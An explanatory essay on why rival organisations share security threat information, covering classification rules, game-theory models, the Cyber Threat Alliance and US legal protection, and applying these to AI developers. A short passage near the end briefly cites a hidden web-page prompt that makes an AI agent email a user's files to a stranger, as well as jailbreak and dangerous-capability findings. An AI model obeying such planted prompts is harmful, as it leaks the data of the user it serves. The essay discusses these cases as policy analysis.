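# Sharing security information among rivals: secrecy, attribution and the lessons for AI governance

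## What rivals share, and what holds them back

Security information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about attackers and weaknesses among organisations that could each be attacked next. Banks, power companies and government agencies do it, as have the companies that build the most advanced AI models since 2025. Many participants compete with one another, and some are governments that spy on one another. A warning may spare the others an attack, but it may also reveal something the sender would rather keep secret.

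### Two banks and one attacker

Two hypothetical banks, Alder and Birch, compete for the same customers in the same country. A criminal group emails both a false invoice. An Alder clerk opens the attachment, which installs a program that connects to a server the group controls. The group then uses a flaw in remote-access software that both banks run to reach Alder's payment system and send $4 million abroad. Alder's security team notices the attack on a Tuesday morning, while the same email is still unopened in a dozen inboxes at Birch.

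Alder now knows five things that Birch would like to know. Alder risks least by sharing the indicators, which are the technical traces of the attack (the server's address, the fingerprint of the malicious file and the subject line of the email). Birch can search its mail and network logs for them within the hour. A file fingerprint reveals almost nothing about Alder, but a long list of network traces reveals more. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) warn in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* that such traces can together let a reader infer who uses a network and which security tools protect it. They advise organizations to share the attackers' addresses and mask their own.

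The group's methods, which security staff call tactics, techniques and procedures, are more useful to Birch and riskier for Alder to share. An attacker can rent a new server in an afternoon, which makes the old address useless to a defender, but a habit of entering through false invoices and moving on through remote-access software probably lasts longer. Alder can hardly explain how the group got from a clerk's computer to the payment system without revealing what its own defences missed. If the account leaks back to the attackers, they may learn what a defender can see and change their timing, target or tools, which Johnson and colleagues call "threat shifting".

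The flaw in the remote-access software is a vulnerability, and Birch has it too. Once Birch knows, it can switch the software off until the maker releases a fix. But Alder has disclosed which product it runs. Until the fix is released, anyone else who learns of the flaw may be able to attack both banks.

The size of Alder's loss, $4 million, helps Birch's security chief persuade the board to pay for a weekend of emergency work, and the route the money took shows her which controls to check. Details of the loss are probably the most damaging of the five items for Alder to share, because depositors, shareholders, supervisors, lawyers and Birch's sales staff could all act on them.

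Last, Alder suspects a known group that may work for a foreign state, because the program resembles one the group used the year before. If the suspicion is right, Birch should look for more than theft, since a state's agents may want to stay in the network and read the mail. But sharing the suspicion means accusing a government, and if it is wrong, Birch will look for the wrong things and Alder will have to answer for a false accusation.

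All of this, except perhaps the amount lost, counts as threat intelligence: information about attackers, their methods and their targets that a defender can act on. The hope is that sharing it will allow "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. Alder can gain as well, because Birch may have found a second server address that Alder missed, and two incidents that looked unrelated may turn out to be one campaign against banks.

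### Who did it, and who supplied the information

The word "attribution" has two meanings in this field. Most often it means a judgement about which person, organisation or state was responsible for an event. Johnson and colleagues also use it for naming the source of a piece of information. Under the heading "Limiting Attribution", they discuss organisations that take part openly in an exchange but want their contributions to stay anonymous. Withholding the source's name is better called source anonymity, so that "attribution" refers only to identifying the culprit. Alder could identify the culprit, itself, or both. It could let an intermediary tell Birch that "a bank" had lost money to a named group, or it could sign a full technical report that doesn't identify the attackers.

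Source anonymity lowers the risk to Alder's reputation, so Alder may share more. But it gives Birch less reason to trust a report, and Birch can no longer tell how many separate sources its reports come from. Two anonymous warnings about the same server may come from two victims, or from Alder through two channels.

### What a government may tell a bank

Suppose an intelligence agency had been watching the group's server and knew about the emails before either bank did. Whether it can warn the banks depends on classification, a government's formal system for restricting access to information whose disclosure would harm national security.

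In the United States the main rules stand in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The power to classify information in the first place belongs to the president, the vice-president, agency heads and other officials who hold it by designation or delegation. They may use it only on information that the government owns, controls or has had produced, and only within listed categories. One category covers intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people, access and techniques by which a service learns things. Another covers weaknesses in infrastructure that bear on national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do, and the expected damage sets the level:

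| Level | Damage that officials could reasonably expect from a leak |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

This system doesn't cover Alder's own logs while Alder holds them, so its rules don't stop a bank that discovers an attack by itself from telling anyone it likes. The problems arise with information the agency has.

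A person may see classified material only if an agency has found them eligible (a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. These conditions apply to individuals, so if Birch's head of security has a clearance, she can attend a briefing and learn the address of the server, but she may not repeat it to an uncleared engineer who would have to block it. Clearing the engineer too is slow and expensive, as Johnson and colleagues point out, and many firms employ people who are not US citizens and so cannot hold a clearance.

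The White House order has an emergency exception. An agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify if there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. The information stays classified afterwards. An attack on a hospital's systems might meet that test, but the theft of $4 million from a bank probably would not.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Even officials who follow these rules will sometimes withhold information a bank needs. For example, warning a bank about emails that only someone with access to a criminal server could have known about would reveal that access, even if the server's address looks harmless by itself.

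### Sharing, reporting and response

On Tuesday, Alder has to consider warning Birch, but it also has to stop the theft and may have a legal duty to notify its supervisor. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates these activities, which people often confuse. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is about AI, but its distinctions also apply to the banks.

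| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, with no need for a triggering event | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants, each giving and receiving | Usually one way, from firm to authority | Varies; the affected firm leads and may call in outsiders |
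| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment, repair and recovery |
| At Alder | Sends Birch the server's address | Notifies its supervisor of the theft | Isolates the clerk's computer and tries to recall the transfers |

Reporting is usually compulsory and sharing usually voluntary, though a firm may also volunteer a report. The difference matters most when sharing triggers a duty to report. If every message to Birch also created a duty to file with the supervisor, Alder's lawyers would tell the security team to write fewer messages. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument about AI developers. It also holds that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels, because a duty broad enough to cover them would swamp the authority with trivial notices. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so it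 has an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Still, the effect on Alder's lawyers is plausible. In slides for a NIST workshop, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

A report also doesn't fix anything by itself. A supervisor who learns of the theft on Wednesday needs staff and a procedure before the report can help Birch.

### Three obstacles

Secrecy rules, uncertain attribution and fear of exposure all limit what Birch learns from Alder. Secrecy rules may prevent the agency that watched the server from giving the server's address to Birch's engineers, and if Alder heard the address in a classified briefing, Alder may not pass it on either. Because attribution is uncertain, Alder must choose between naming a suspect who may be innocent, leaving out something Birch could use, and waiting for better evidence while the email stays in Birch's inboxes. Fear of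 exposure makes silence look safer to Alder, since anything it sends to Birch may reach its customers, its regulator or a court.

Johnson and colleagues also list incompatible data formats, a shortage of trained staff, and more incoming material than a security team can process. Money and engineering can solve most of these practical problems, but they help much less when a bank's lawyers have told it not to share information.

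President Trump's AI advisers discussed that last fear in Washington in November 2026. They considered how to get operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

How hard the obstacles are to remove depends on the kind of rivalry. Alder and Birch share a legal system, so they can sign a confidentiality agreement that a judge will enforce. A legislature can also give them a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it acts within stated conditions. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) offers such protection, although CNA gave December 2026 as its expiry date.

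A common legal system also creates a risk, because a court may treat talks between competitors as collusion. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The alleged agreement concerns the pace of AI development, which is very different from a warning about a malicious server, but a cautious lawyer may still discourage such warnings to avoid having to explain the difference to a jury.

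Rival states have no common legislature to grant them immunity and no court that could enforce a promise to keep shared security information confidential. A government that warns a rival has to rely on the rival's interest in keeping its word. The rival may also be the attacker, which Alder hardly needs to consider when it calls Birch. Secrecy rules are also stricter between governments. Under the White House order of 2009, an agency needs specific authorisation, such as a statute, a direction from the president or the consent of the agency that produced the material, before it gives another agency's classified information to a foreign government. Officials must also presume that any unauthorised disclosure of what a foreign government has told them damages national security, so a warning from abroad is hard to pass on to a bank.

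Companies that work across borders are an intermediate case. If Birch had its headquarters in another country, the two banks could still sign a contract, but Johnson and colleagues note that multinational firms must deal with differing privacy laws and the usual ban on giving classified information to foreign nationals.

### From sector centres to AI exchanges

Organised sharing among American firms goes back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which the White House explained to the public in May 1998 in *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure Protection*. According to the abstract in the Office of Justice Programs' *Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure*, the directive required federal officials to encourage a centre that would collect and analyse information from private companies and pass it to industry and to a threat centre run by the FBI.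 The directive covered both physical and electronic dangers, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) found that the work had concentrated on the electronic ones. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) followed, each a hub for the firms of one sector. AI received separate treatment much later. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a playbook for the voluntary sharing of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which by its count about 150 specialists had helped to shape. The Forum's members signed their own sharing agreement that March. President Trump's AI Action Plan then called for an ISAC devoted to AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, but in February 2026 the official in charge of cybersecurity at CISA knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A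 government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities came first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury and other agencies thirty days to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It now operates under the name Gold Eagle, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of joining to consider how it will handle liability and confidentiality. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for another venture, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

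## Judging whether each party gains from sharing

Alder's warning would burden Alder and benefit Birch. Alder gains only if Birch sends something useful back, and Birch will make the same calculation about Alder. Economists began to model this choice in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to set up the first ISACs.

### A single exchange

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two banks gains 10 from receiving a report and loses 5 by giving one. Of that 5, 3 comes from exposure and staff time, and 2 from making a competitor safer. Each bank has to decide whether to share before it knows what the other will do.

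| | Birch shares | Birch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder −5, Birch 10 |
| Alder withholds | Alder 10, Birch −5 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

If Birch shares, Alder gets 10 by withholding and only 5 by sharing. If Birch withholds, Alder gets 0 by withholding and loses 5 by sharing. Alder does better by withholding in both cases, and so does Birch. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 5 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

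*Value of Information Sharing* (Skorupka and Boiney, 2018) draws on more than 30 assessments of public and private organisations by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research company. Some organisations doubted that sharing was worth the risk, for example because they were unsure how others would use the information. Some doubted that it was worth the effort, partly because they had trouble filtering the information they received.

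### Living off a partner's spending

Firms may have a reason to withhold security information even if sharing it costs them nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) reached this conclusion in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a model of two firms in which the sender bears no direct cost and neither firm wins customers when the other suffers a breach. They left out that competitive gain to look for less obvious obstacles to sharing.

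Each firm in the model chooses its security spending, x, to minimize its total expected cost, P × L + x, where P is the probability of a breach and L is the loss from one. P falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. P also falls as the firm receives more from its partner, an amount equal to the partner's spending multiplied by the fraction of its security knowledge that the partner shares. The firm spends until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

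In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose Alder and Birch would each spend 10 if they had no contact, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each bank then spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so it is as safe as before for two-thirds of the money. If Alder stops sharing, Birch loses its 3.33 and goes back to spending 10. Alder gains from this because it still receives half of what Birch learns, which is now worth 5, and can cut its own spending to 5.

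Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms may choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone) is for both to share nothing. A misprint in their fifth proposition reverses the key inequality, but the proof shows that a firm's costs rise with the fraction it shares. Calling this the only equilibrium is slightly too strong. Once Alder shares nothing, Birch spends 10 whether it shares or not, so Birch has no reason in the model to stop sharing too, although even a small direct cost of sharing would give it one.

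If an outside body could enforce sharing for free, both firms' total costs would fall, but their security might not improve, because each firm responds to help by spending less. Gordon and colleagues give one example in which security improves and one in which it gets slightly worse. In the first, the chance of a breach, P, is 1/[(x + 1)(y + 1)], where x is the firm's own spending and y is what arrives from the partner. With a loss of 100 and no sharing, a firm spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If y is 3, it spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%. In the second, which uses a different formula for P, sharing reduces spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%, though the firm's total cost still falls. These calculations leave out harm to anyone outside the two firms, so a bank supervisor might object to an arrangement that both banks like.

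Gordon and colleagues propose that the hub charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, minus a fixed credit equal to what those losses would be expected to total if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. After Alder's theft, Birch would owe the hub $4 million minus its credit. Birch would then care about Alder's losses as much as its own, and if all members behaved well, the payments would average zero. The hub would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. Gordon and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, and a bank seems unlikely to join on such terms.

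Their evidence for free-riding was thin. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Either free-riding or embarrassment could explain these figures.

### When a safer competitor is good for business

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put competition for customers back into the problem and reached a more hopeful answer. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then sets its price. Sharing puts the sender at risk because a leak would frighten its customers, and this cost rises faster the more the firm shares. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that Next Generation Software Services broke with the reporting centre CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had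 passed its vulnerability information to third parties, including potential competitors. But sharing also raises demand for the recipient's product, since customers trust a firm more when it learns from its rival's experience.

Alder might welcome higher demand for Birch because of its effect on prices. If customers value Birch's services more, Birch can charge more for them, and Alder can then raise its own prices without losing as many customers to Birch. The more alike the two products are, the more both firms gain from weaker price competition. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore predict more sharing in more competitive industries, as long as a firm's own investment in security does not take too many customers from its rival. They also predict more sharing by larger firms, which earn the benefit on more sales.

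In the two-bank illustration, the 2 that Alder loses by helping a competitor could become a gain if sharing made price competition milder. If milder competition were worth 4 to Alder, it would gain 4 − 3 = 1 by giving a report, and it would share even in a single round.

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to the sender | None | Leaks that drive customers away |
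| Main benefit to the recipient | Fewer breaches for the same spending | Higher demand and cheaper security |
| Recipient's security spending | Falls or stays the same | Usually rises |
| Sharing without outside incentives | None | Some, but less than is best for society |

The disagreement is about how sharing affects customer demand. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if sharing reduces demand for the recipient's product, both firms share nothing. They also assume that, when firms share nothing, the benefits of starting to share exceed the losses from leaks. The model is therefore better at explaining how the amount of sharing varies than why rivals share at all. Few depositors know whether their bank exchanges indicators with other banks, so the model probably fits Alder and Birch badly. It is a better fit for companies that sell security products, which Gal-Or and Ghose use as an example, noting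 that large corporations buy from them.

If what Alder shares lowers Birch's cost of serving each additional customer, Birch may cut its prices, which gives Alder a reason to share less. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that this case is closer to the free-riding in the earlier model.

Both papers find that firms left to themselves share too little, but their models imply different remedies. A hub needs payments or penalties where Gordon and colleagues are right. Where Gal-Or and Ghose are right, bringing competitors together to agree on how much to share and invest helps even without these, provided they don't also agree on prices. Neither model allows for a firm that shares false or useless information.

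### What exposure costs

Both papers called for rigorous empirical studies, but some later researchers on incentives have asked firms for their views without testing the models' predictions. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2025), in *Share and benefit*, interviewed 15 security professionals and found that organisations prefer to share with recipients they know, both to build trust and to comply with European data-protection law. The two-firm models can't represent that preference, because each firm has only one possible recipient. In a larger group, how much a firm stands to lose by giving a report depends on who else will read it.

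Stock prices offer a firmer measure of exposure. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved in the days around an announcement if they had followed the market, and treat the difference from their actual movement as the effect of the news. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier event study, by Gordon, Loeb, Campbell and Zhou, as evidence that some security breaches cause statistically significant falls in a firm's market value. The finding covers only some breaches, which is important for Alder's lawyers, who may be inclined to assume that every disclosure is a disaster.

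An event study measures the response to public news, and that response includes the damage from the breach itself. A confidential message to Birch becomes public only if someone leaks it, so Alder should multiply the loss from publicity by the chance that sharing will cause it. If publicity would cost 40 and the chance of a leak is 5%, the expected loss is 2. Adding 1 for an hour or two of staff time gives the total of 3 in the illustration. If Alder has to announce the theft next week anyway, the total cost of telling Birch today is lower.

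Sharing may also protect the sender. Fisher (2003) reported on a model by Stuart Schechter and a fellow Harvard researcher in which firms that share information about attacks become less attractive targets. A likely reason is that a method used against one member soon stops working against the others. This would deter attackers from targeting Alder only if they knew or guessed that it belonged to such a group. The researchers also expected many of the benefits to take time.

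### Repeating the exchange

Alder and Birch will face more attackers next month, so Alder might share today to keep Birch's reports coming. Suppose they exchange reports every round, and sharing ends for good if either bank notices the other withholding. Let b be the value of receiving a report, s what a bank loses by giving one, and q the probability that a bank notices when the other withholds in a given round. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the banks are impatient or expect the arrangement to end for some other reason.

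If both banks keep sharing, each earns b − s in every round. The total value today is

V = (b − s) + δ(b − s) + δ²(b − s) + … = (b − s)/(1 − δ).

If Alder withholds once, it saves s immediately. With probability q, Birch notices and Alder loses all future sharing, which is worth δV today. Alder therefore has reason to keep sharing only if qδV is at least s:

qδ(b − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ s.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

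δ ≥ s/[s + (b − s)q].

The same condition applies to a plan to withhold in every round until Birch notices. If b = 10, s = 5 and the banks always notice withholding (q = 1), sharing can last when δ is at least 0.5. If they notice it only a quarter of the time (q = 0.25), δ must be at least 0.8. Legal protection that reduced s to 3 would lower this minimum from 0.8 to about 0.63.

In practice q is low, because information a bank withholds leaves little trace. If Alder sends nothing in March, Birch can't tell whether Alder withheld something or had a quiet month. Birch may find out only from a lawsuit two years later, if at all. As q approaches 0, the required discount factor approaches 1, and no realistic amount of patience is enough. The calculation also ignores the possibility that Birch suspects Alder wrongly. If one mistaken suspicion ended sharing for good, even honest partners would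 eventually stop.

The time between rounds also matters. If the banks exchange server addresses every week and discount the future at 10% a year, δ is about 0.998. If they exchange only accounts of serious thefts, and each has one to report every three years, δ is about 0.75, which is too low to sustain sharing at q = 0.25 unless legal protection has reduced s. Frequent, routine exchanges are therefore easier to sustain than rare and important ones, even if a bank loses as much by giving each report.

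### Paying for membership in data

A hub can make withholding easier to notice by counting what each member contributes. The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit that governments may not join, does this among companies that compete to sell security products and services. Its president, Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told SiliconANGLE (2018) that members "have to actually give in order to receive." Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started the CTA in 2014 as an informal agreement, according to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm. They made it a formal organisation in 2017, with Cisco and Check Point as additional founders.

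Daniel explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An observable (roughly, an indicator) earned 5 points if the alliance had not seen it before. Each piece of context, such as the group that probably used the file or the industry it targeted, earned 10. A member could therefore meet the minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 400 new observables, each with two pieces of context.

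This formula rewarded more than volume, since it favoured new material and gave twice as many points for a piece of context as for an observable. But as Daniel described it, points did not depend on whether the context was correct or whether another member had used the information to stop an attack. A company with a large automated collection could meet the minimum every day and still keep its most valuable discovery to itself. In terms of the repeated game, the rule makes the CTA almost certain to notice a member that sends too little, but does much less to help it find out what a member has left out.

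Daniel said in 2017 that the CTA would refine the scoring as it learned what members found useful. In a later SC Media interview, *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, he said the bylaws set a weekly minimum for contributions and that submissions are graded. He said the CTA could expel a company that contributed too little but had never needed to. That may be because the threat works or because the minimum is easy for a large security company to meet. In Palo Alto Networks' podcast episode *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), the company's Michael Sikorski, a CTA board member, interviewed Daniel and said that points still helped decide which companies stayed in the CTA.

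Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies* reported more than 280 million shared observables, at an average of 350,000 to 400,000 a day. These totals don't show whether the data is useful. Judging that would require looking at what recipients did with it.

The success that Daniel cites most often would have earned few points under the 2017 formula. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, security companies assumed that it travelled by email and searched for the messages. CTA members learned on a call that none of them had found any, so they began to look for another route. Daniel told SC Media that this probably saved 24 to 72 hours. The estimate is his own, but the episode shows how valuable a negative finding can be, and a formula that counts observables has no obvious way to score one.

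The CTA's early-sharing programme avoids some of these problems. Members generally send one another research 24 to 72 hours before they publish it, on the understanding that nobody will release it first. The author has already decided to publish the work, so gives up little by sharing it early. Other members can see on publication day whether the author warned them, which makes q close to 1. Sikorski said that the advance notice lets his team prepare protections before customers ask about a competitor's findings. By the time of the Dark Reading report, members had shared research early more than 675 times.

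Daniel's explanation of why competitors take part shares one idea with Gal-Or and Ghose's model, that a better-informed rival need not be bad for business. He argued in the Palo Alto Networks interview that almost no security company makes its money by selling raw indicators, and that companies compete on what their products do with the information, so each can gain from a larger common supply. He also acknowledged difficulties, including worries about liability and that sharing is usually someone's fifth or sixth priority. The CTA's rules reduce some of these. Members may not discuss products, prices or future plans at meetings. They have also agreed to warn a competitor before publishing research on attackers' use of a flaw in its product, and to avoid sensationalism when they publish.

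A minimum contribution can also keep out small organisations with useful data. The anti-malware testing body AMTSO runs a smaller exchange of malicious files, and its *RTTL whitepaper* (2025) encourages members to supply at least 200 new samples a day, or 1,400 a week, to gain full access. Computer emergency response teams send only 225 to 800 a week, yet AMTSO considers them vital and lets them contribute for free without becoming members. It also contacts contributors whose samples have little value. By AMTSO's own count, about 90% of submitted samples prove to be malicious and about 30% of new threats appear in the exchange before anywhere else. Those figures are a better measure of usefulness than a daily total, but they don't show whether anyone blocked an attack.

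*Stop the flood*, a talk at the Virus Bulletin security conference, went further and proposed scoring contributors on quality and on how useful their data is to a particular recipient. The speakers argued that overemphasising quantity can weaken defences, and that locally gathered information is often worth more to defenders in the same region. Under such a system, Alder's report of the false invoice might earn a high score from Birch and almost nothing from a power company. But the hub would need honest ratings from recipients, and Birch might have little reason to spend time rating a report once it had blocked the server.

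## Securing legal protection for an exchange

Some of the risks Alder takes by warning Birch are legal. A customer might sue over the disclosure, a regulator might use it as evidence of weak controls, or a court might mistake the banks' messages for collusion. The 2015 Act is the main protection against these risks in the United States, but it covers only certain kinds of information shared for a certain purpose. It will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

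The most important kind of information is the "cyber threat indicator", which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list. The list includes security vulnerabilities, "a method of defeating a security control", an attacker's remote control of a system and the harm an incident has caused. Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator* shows that the list also includes ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, such as the false invoice. The legal term is therefore much broader than the technical traces that security staff call indicators, and most of what Alder knows probably falls within it. The Act also covers "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks the group's server.

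A company may share either kind with other companies or with the government, but only to protect information systems or the data on them. The US statute, published on govinfo, grants this permission "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but the permission does not override the rules on classified information.

### Six legal risks

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and messages between them can be evidence of such an agreement. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1503*, the 2015 Act lets private companies exchange indicators and help each other against cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans. Alder may tell Birch about the flaw in the remote-access software, but if the two banks then agree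 never to buy from its maker again, a court could treat the agreement as an unlawful boycott.

Privacy law matters because Alder's evidence includes other people's communications. Federal wiretap law restricts the interception of messages, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a company that carries or stores messages for others may disclose. The 2015 Act lets a company monitor its own systems for threats and share the indicators it finds despite these laws. Before sharing, PolicyRisk explains, the company must remove personal details that aren't directly related to the threat, or use a tool that does so. Alder can send Birch the invoice's subject line, the sender's address and the attachment, but it should delete the clerk's name and anything about real customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports that recent inspector-general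 reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. But inspectors general audit federal agencies, so their reviews are little evidence of how carefully companies edit what they send to each other.

The Act only partly removes the danger of losing legal privilege. After the theft, Alder's lawyers may hire investigators to help them prepare for lawsuits. The investigators' report may then be privileged, so opponents in court can't demand it, but showing it to an outsider can end the privilege. Under the Act, a company doesn't waive any privilege by giving indicators to the federal government, but the Act has no matching rule for giving them to a competitor. Alder should therefore send Birch a short technical notice written by its security team from the logs, and not share the investigators' report.

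Public-records requests are a risk only when Alder tells the government, because a message that stays between two banks is not a government record. Without protection, a journalist or a competitor could ask an agency for Alder's message under the Freedom of Information Act. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explains that the 2015 Act exempts information that companies share under it from disclosure under that law and similar state laws. Someone who sues Birch over a later breach could still ask the court to order Birch to hand over Alder's warning, perhaps to show that Birch knew about the flaw and did nothing.

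Regulators may not use indicators that a company has shared with the federal government under the Act to regulate that company's lawful activities, including by bringing an enforcement action. State and local governments face a similar limit. But the U.S. Code makes an exception for rules about cybersecurity, allowing shared indicators to "inform the development or implementation of regulations". A supervisor could read fifty reports of theft through remote-access software and write a rule requiring banks to secure that software. It could also penalise Alder for weak controls if it learned about them from an ordinary inspection or a compulsory incident report.

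The protection against lawsuits has the strongest wording. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) provides that "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators in accordance with the Act, and that a court must promptly dismiss such a case. If Alder mistakenly lists a florist's server as malicious and Birch blocks it, this rule should stop the florist from suing either bank over the message. It doesn't stop depositors from suing Alder over the theft, since their complaint would be about Alder's security, not its warning. The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so Alder should check whether its software licence forbids disclosing flaws.

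To be protected from lawsuits, a company that shares information with the federal government must also use the channel the Act prescribes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1505*. In most cases this is the system that the Department of Homeland Security runs, but there are exceptions, such as when a bank discusses a threat with its own federal regulator. If Alder's security chief calls a friend at the FBI instead, Alder may keep the exemption from public-records law but lose its protection from lawsuits.

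FindLaw's *Protection from liability* shows that the Act doesn't require a company to share information, warn others or act on what it receives. A company can therefore join an exchange without taking on a new statutory duty to respond to every message, though other laws may still require it to act. If Birch ignores a precise warning and loses its customers' money, its lawyers can't use the Act to prove that it behaved reasonably.

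### Three messages between AI developers

Suppose the competitors are two AI developers instead of two banks. One finds an intruder in its network sending stolen files to a particular internet address, and it shares that address with the other. The Act clearly covers this message because the address helps to identify an attack on an information system, and it makes no difference that the victim builds AI models. The Congressional Research Service gives a malicious website as one example of what the government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme distributes. The sender still has to remove irrelevant personal details.

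A warning about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is harder to classify, largely because it depends on what the safeguards were protecting. If a prompt hidden in a web page makes an AI agent email its user's files to a stranger, it is a method of defeating a control that protects information, and the Act probably covers the warning. If a prompt makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the safeguard has failed, but nobody has stolen data or damaged a computer.

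This second prompt may not meet the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its contents. It excludes "any action that solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A court could conclude that someone who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has only violated the terms of service. The developer could reply that a model is itself an information system, and that the prompt has damaged its integrity by making it behave as its operator forbids. Either reading is plausible. The developer's case is stronger if the forbidden answer is working malware, since a warning may then protect the computers that the malware would attack. It is also stronger if the user is a business customer, because the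 exclusion mentions only consumer terms.

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The developer wants to warn its competitors, since their next models may be able to do the same. It would have no good claim to protection under the Act for this warning, because the result doesn't describe an attack or a flaw in a computer system, and the harm is chemical. A result showing that the model can break into corporate networks is closer to the Act's subject, but a high score on a hacking test doesn't identify any particular threat. If the model found a specific flaw in widely used software during the test, the developer could share the flaw as a vulnerability and leave out the score.

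The test result also carries more antitrust risk than the other two messages. It reveals what an unreleased product can do, and sharing it could naturally lead to a discussion of whether to delay the release. The Act's antitrust exemption doesn't cover exchanges about future competitive plans, and the lawsuit against four AI developers already alleges an agreement on the pace of development. A developer's lawyers would want a separate legal basis before approving this message.

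Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance is more positive about the Act as a whole. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He still wanted Congress to update them, and gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone queries a competitor's model to train another model on its answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions don't explicitly cover industrial control equipment or devices such as home routers either.

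The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the same problem in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Its staff reviewed documents, interviewed officials and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. Some of them saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). They also thought that a law that predates generative AI made it difficult to report AI-specific threats. These are expert opinions, and GAO did not measure how many messages companies had withheld. One of the report's 16 policy options is to improve the sharing of threat information, including through long-term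 liability protection. GAO presents the options for policymakers to consider and does not recommend that Congress adopt any of them.

### Sharing without the Act's protection

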